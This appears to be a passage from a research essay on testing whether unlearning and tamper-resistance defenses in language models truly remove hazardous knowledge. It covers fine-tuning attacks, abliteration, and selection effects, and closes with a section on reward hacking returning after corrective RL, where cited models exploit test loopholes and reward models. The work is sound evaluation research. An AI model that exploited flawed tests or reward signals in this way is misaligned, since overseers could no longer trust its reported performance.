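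The tester then sweeps over seeds, learning rates, schedules and data. *TamperBench*'s 40 trials per attack and model are a reasonable start. If the claim is about a defense method and not just one finished model, the tester also has to apply the method several times. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this for defenses against abliteration, a direct edit of the weights that removes a model's refusals. It trains each defense with three seeds and attacks with three seeds, in all nine combinations, which separates variation due to the defense's seed from variation due to the attack's. It also checks automatically that no test prompt appears in the training data.

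The tester runs the held-out attacks only after the developer has frozen the candidate. These should include an unfamiliar optimizer, an unfamiliar training objective, an attack by someone who knows how the defense works, and rescaling of the weights. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues argue that a guarantee has to hold for the fastest-relearning version of the model that an attacker can reach with little compute. Their recovery time counts only training steps, so the tester has to report the compute used for rescaling separately.

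The remaining criteria are the benign-learning control, the probes that need no training, and general ability before and after the attack. Most take little compute, so the tester can run them earlier, as long as the developer doesn't see the results until the candidate is final.

A model should have to pass every criterion, because an average would let a good score on one hide a failure on another. But this rule will reject some good models. If a good model has a 5% probability of failing each of seven criteria by chance, independently, it fails at least one of them 30% of the time. The plan should therefore set in advance how many extra seeds to run when a model fails a criterion, and the final result should count all the runs.

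The report then gives the worst-case recovery time, the number of trials used to estimate it, the number of candidates the developer submitted, and the kinds of attack the tester did not try.

### The known cases against the criteria

The table applies these criteria to five cases, using the experiments described in the earlier sections. "Caught" means the result would lead a tester to reject the model.

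| Criterion | Plain unlearning | TAR | SpecDef | Distribution-specific curvature control | Filtered training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep over seeds, learning rates and schedules | Caught | Caught | Not caught at high strength | Untested | Caught |
| Held-out optimizers | Caught | Caught | Caught at moderate strength only | Untested | Untested |
| Rewriting the weights before the attack | Caught | Caught in some runs | Caught | Untested | Caught |
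| Attack with harmless data | Caught | Caught | Untested | Untested | Not caught |
| Comparison with a reference model | Caught | Untested | Untested | Untested | Not applicable |
| Benign-learning control | Untested | Untested | Caught in a small network | Untested | Untested |
| Probes without training | Not caught | Caught in the first release only | Caught if used without unlearning | Untested | Not caught |
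| General ability before and after the attack | Caught for some methods | Caught | Caught | Untested | Not caught |

SpecDef used alone leaves the hazardous answers in place, so asking the questions is enough to reveal the failure. The small network in the table was trained to separate two spirals, a harmless task that it learned much worse with most optimizers after SpecDef. None of the other cases has a result for the benign-learning control, although it is an obvious check and takes little compute.

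"Caught" means something different in the last column. The filtered model relearned within 126 steps at a high learning rate, so a test that requires slow relearning would reject it. Rejecting it is right if the developer claims that attacks take a lot of training, but wrong if the developer claims only that the model never learned from those texts. The attack with harmless data gave the more sensible result, since it recovered nothing.

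Two criteria are enough to catch plain unlearning, TAR and strong SpecDef. The sweep catches plain unlearning and TAR, and a check of general ability after the attack catches SpecDef, because attacks on it end in a ruined model. Rewriting the weights seems to catch all three by itself, but SpecDef needed a different rewriting from the other two, and the tester had to know how SpecDef works.

A claim of removal also requires a comparison with a reference model that never knew the material. This keeps the test from rejecting a model just because it learns the material as easily as the reference does. The comparison should also catch Huang and colleagues' selective gate, which passes the other two criteria.

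These three criteria would still miss an obstacle tuned to match the reference's relearning speed, at least until the tester tried other optimizers or scales. No fine-tuning test would reveal knowledge that survives in a form that training doesn't use, like the tiny weight whose sign still gave the answer. It is not yet known how distribution-specific curvature control would do, because none of the experiments described so far attacked it.

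### Choosing among candidates

A developer can spoil this test without ever training on it. Suppose 20 candidate models all rely on obstruction, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%.$$

To bring this down to 5%, each candidate's chance of a wrong pass would have to be about 0.26%. It is simpler to repeat the test with new seeds on any candidate that passes. An obstructed model then has a 0.25% chance of passing both rounds, and the chance that at least one of the 20 does is about 4.9%.

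Repeating a test only reduces the chance that a model passes by luck. A model that obstructs AdamW but not Sophia will pass an AdamW test every time, and trying more candidates makes it more likely that one of them has such an obstacle. *TamperBench* demonstrates the effect with a weak attack limited to 64 steps and 2% harmful data. It first found the attack's strongest settings on an undefended model, then tuned two defenses against that one attack. For Booster, a defense that trains a model to weaken the effect of harmful updates, tuning lowered the harmfulness score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. The scores after tuning come from a new search for the best weak attack on the tuned model, so the defense had improved against that kind of attack. Against the full-strength attack, every version of both defenses, tuned or not, ended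 with a harmfulness score of 0.82 or higher.

Selecting models with a test still undermines it much less than training on it does. The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* considers a case where 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer adds the test to the training objective and the test is easy to get around, the misaligned models learn to pass, and a passing model is still aligned only about 10% of the time. If the developer instead discards every model that fails and tries another idea, a passing model is aligned 50% of the time, because 9% of ideas produce an aligned model that passes and another 9% produce a misaligned model that passes.

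The same arithmetic applies to removal as to alignment, and the result depends heavily on the starting odds. If only 5% of candidates have removed the knowledge, and the test passes 90% of those and 5% of the others, just under half of the models that pass have removed it. Unlearning methods that remove much knowledge are rare, so 5% may not be too pessimistic.

A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that the candidates are not independent. The same team builds them from the same ideas, so each failure is also evidence that the ideas are bad. Suppose there is an equal chance that half of a team's candidates remove the knowledge and that none do, and the test is as accurate as before. If the first candidate passes, there is an 86% chance that it has removed the knowledge. If five candidates fail and the sixth passes, the chance for the sixth is only 31%. The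 passing result is the same in both cases, so a report that omits the failures leaves out most of what a reader needs to interpret it.

The developer's own tests can also favor the wrong candidate if they differ from the final test. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a system that predicts from training data whether a model will become misaligned. On validation data that contained only weaker models, flexible predictors scored up to 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, and a simple one scored 0.92. On stronger models, the simple predictor scored higher, at 0.79 against 0.74 to 0.77. The team had expected this and chose the predictor by leaving out one model at a time. A developer can similarly judge each defense on a kind of attack that was not used to build it.

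Selection can continue from one generation of models to the next. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) defines selection pressure as how much a model's test performance counts toward whether the next generation reuses its data or design. Even if a company never trains on a relearning test, its training recipes may drift toward those that happened to pass.

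### Limiting what the developer learns

The developer should get a limited number of attempts at the test, agreed in advance. Someone else should run the final test, using attacks they wrote down before seeing the candidate. Once the developer has seen an attack's results, that attack counts as training material, and the next candidate needs new held-out attacks. The tester should also search as hard for attacks as the developer did for defenses. If the developer tried 500 settings and the tester tried three, a pass mostly reflects the developer's greater effort.

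The rule about new attacks is hard to follow because good attacks are hard to invent. In 2015, Dwork and colleagues addressed the same problem for ordinary datasets with a way to reuse held-out data many times. An analyst asks a question, such as how accurate a model is, and a program computes the answer on both the training data and the held-out data. If the two agree closely, the analyst receives only the training answer and learns almost nothing about the held-out data. If they disagree, the analyst receives the held-out answer with random noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget.

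A tester could copy this by telling the developer only whether the held-out attacks give similar results to the developer's own. The mathematical guarantee would not apply, because it assumes the held-out data are a random sample from the population of interest. Attacks are not a random sample, and the tester cares about the worst attack rather than the average one.

The useful principle is to reveal little about each result, because the more models a developer could arrive at, the more likely it is that one of them fits a gap in the attacks. If the tester answers only "pass" or "fail" and the developer stops at the first pass, the next model can depend only on how many have failed, so three attempts can lead to at most three different models. If the tester reports the recovery time in ten bands, the second model can depend on ten different answers and the third on a hundred combinations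 of answers, which makes 111 possible models.

### When the whole test becomes the target

Developers might also train a model to meet all the criteria at once, especially if passing the test became a condition for release. The model would then need only to relearn at the reference's speed under the listed optimizers, learn harmless tasks normally and keep working after an attack. Removing the knowledge would produce such a model, but so might a selective obstacle to relearning, set to the right strength. Adding criteria makes the obstacle harder to build, perhaps harder than removing the knowledge, but nobody has shown that any set of criteria makes it that hard.

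A related experiment is discouraging. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes training a language model in a clinical setting against a reward model, which scores its answers. The researchers collected the ways the language model exploited the scores and retrained the reward model to resist them. In a new run, the language model exploited the reward model again, mostly in different ways. It received scores throughout training, which is harsher on the reward model than a few attempts at a test.

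Training on some of the criteria may still be worthwhile. The reply about alignment proxies points out that the odds after a test are the odds before it times the strength of the test. Training on a criterion makes it a weaker test but may also produce better models. If the strength falls from 18 to 2, the training has to raise the odds of removal ninefold just to keep the odds after the test the same. TAR is not encouraging, because training against simulated attacks mostly taught the model to spoil them. An attack with harmless data may be better to train on, as long as the tester keeps the other criteria out of both training and selection.

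### Testing for the return of reward hacking

Most of this procedure also applies to a habit learned in reinforcement learning (RL), such as cheating. In RL, a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. The "attacker" is usually the developer's own next training run, so the first attack tested should be that run, with its real tasks, optimizer and length. For a claim about accidental relearning, the tester reports the share of such runs in which cheating returns. The benign-learning control becomes essential here, because whatever slows the return of cheating could also slow the training the developer wants.

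Published relearning experiments on reward hacking are very rare. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, an open coding model, on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests that had three known loopholes. They counted a solution as a hack if it passed at least 80% of these tests and less than 10% of the complete set. The model reached a hack rate of 25% after 164 steps. At about step 180, when the rate was 40%, they switched a copy to a reward based on the complete tests. The copy's hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. After 80 steps on the complete tests, they switched it back to the incomplete ones, and its hack rate returned to 25% in 22 steps, 7.5 times as fast as the first time.

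This looks like strong evidence that the corrective training only suppressed the habit. But the comparison has the same problem as models that start at different distances from a threshold, and in RL the starting point matters even more. A model can only receive a reward for cheating if it sometimes cheats. Suppose it cheats with probability $p$, a hack earns a reward of 1 and an honest attempt earns nothing. If a single number controls $p$ through the usual logistic function, one step of gradient ascent changes $p$ by about

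$$\Delta p\approx\eta\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

In this simple model, getting from 0.3% to 25% takes about ten times as many steps as getting there from 3%. A starting rate of 0.4% in the first run would be enough to explain the whole 7.5-fold difference. The real effect of the starting rate is probably smaller, because the team's training algorithm, GRPO, gives rare successes extra weight.

The first run allows a fairer comparison. Beigi and colleagues report that its hack rate rose over the final sixty steps. If that run ended near step 200, the last checkpoint they describe, the rise began around step 140 and reached 25% about 25 steps later, close to the 22 steps it took the second time. The model skipped those first 140 steps when relearning, but once it was cheating occasionally, it seems to have relearned no faster than it had first learned.

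Beigi and colleagues think that the model learned to understand the flawed tests in those early steps and did not forget it. They asked each version of the model about a fixed set of hacked solutions and measured how often it recognized that a solution was wrong, predicted that the tests would accept it, and could explain why. An honest model did all three in about 15% of cases. For the model that had cheated, the rate stayed near 73% during the corrective training, when it had almost stopped cheating. With random rewards, the rate fell back toward 15% within 70 steps.

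The explanation is plausible, but requiring a model to lose this ability is a poor criterion, because a good code reviewer has it too. The ability also doesn't track cheating very well across models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored highest of the models compared, at 82%, but cheated less than the other instruction-tuned models of similar size.

A matched reference model would help settle the question. This would be the original model, trained on the complete tests for 260 steps to match the corrected model's total training, and then switched to the flawed tests. If it also reached 25% in about 22 steps, the corrected model's quick return would be due to general coding practice, not its earlier cheating. If it took 160 steps, the corrected model must have kept some effect of that cheating.

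How fast a reference model learns to cheat depends heavily on the model and the tasks, so results from one setting can't be used for another. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which studies models trained to follow a written character, compares ordinary coding RL with RL that rewards hacking, using a benchmark that a model can pass only by cheating. A model trained on assigned rules cheated 0.5% of the time after ordinary RL and 52% after RL that rewarded hacking. For a model trained on rules with reasons behind them, the figures were 6.4% and 13%. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a Qwen model whose earlier training examples contained no hacks hardly cheated during the entire RL run, even though it could have.

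A reference that never starts to cheat brings back the censoring problem. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), easier training tasks slowed the growth of hacking. To check whether this was only a delay, the researchers extended the runs from 400 to 800 steps and found nearly the same hack rates. A relearning test should likewise extend the run of any model that seems to resist, and report the final rate as well as the recovery time.

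Looking inside the model seems less promising. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) compared an original model, a model after honest RL and a model that had learned to hack. The directions in their internal activity for three concepts, including taking shortcuts, were almost identical. Finding such a direction therefore doesn't show that a model had previously learned to hack.

Because the developer runs the later training, it can also repair the tasks. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how Xiaomi had an agent search its training environments for exploits. The agent found many that Xiaomi had not seen during training and that its existing cleanup did not cover. Xiaomi kept fixing the environments until the agent found no more. This could prevent more cheating than any resistance in the weights, but the environments have been tested against only one agent, and a stronger model may find flaws it missed.
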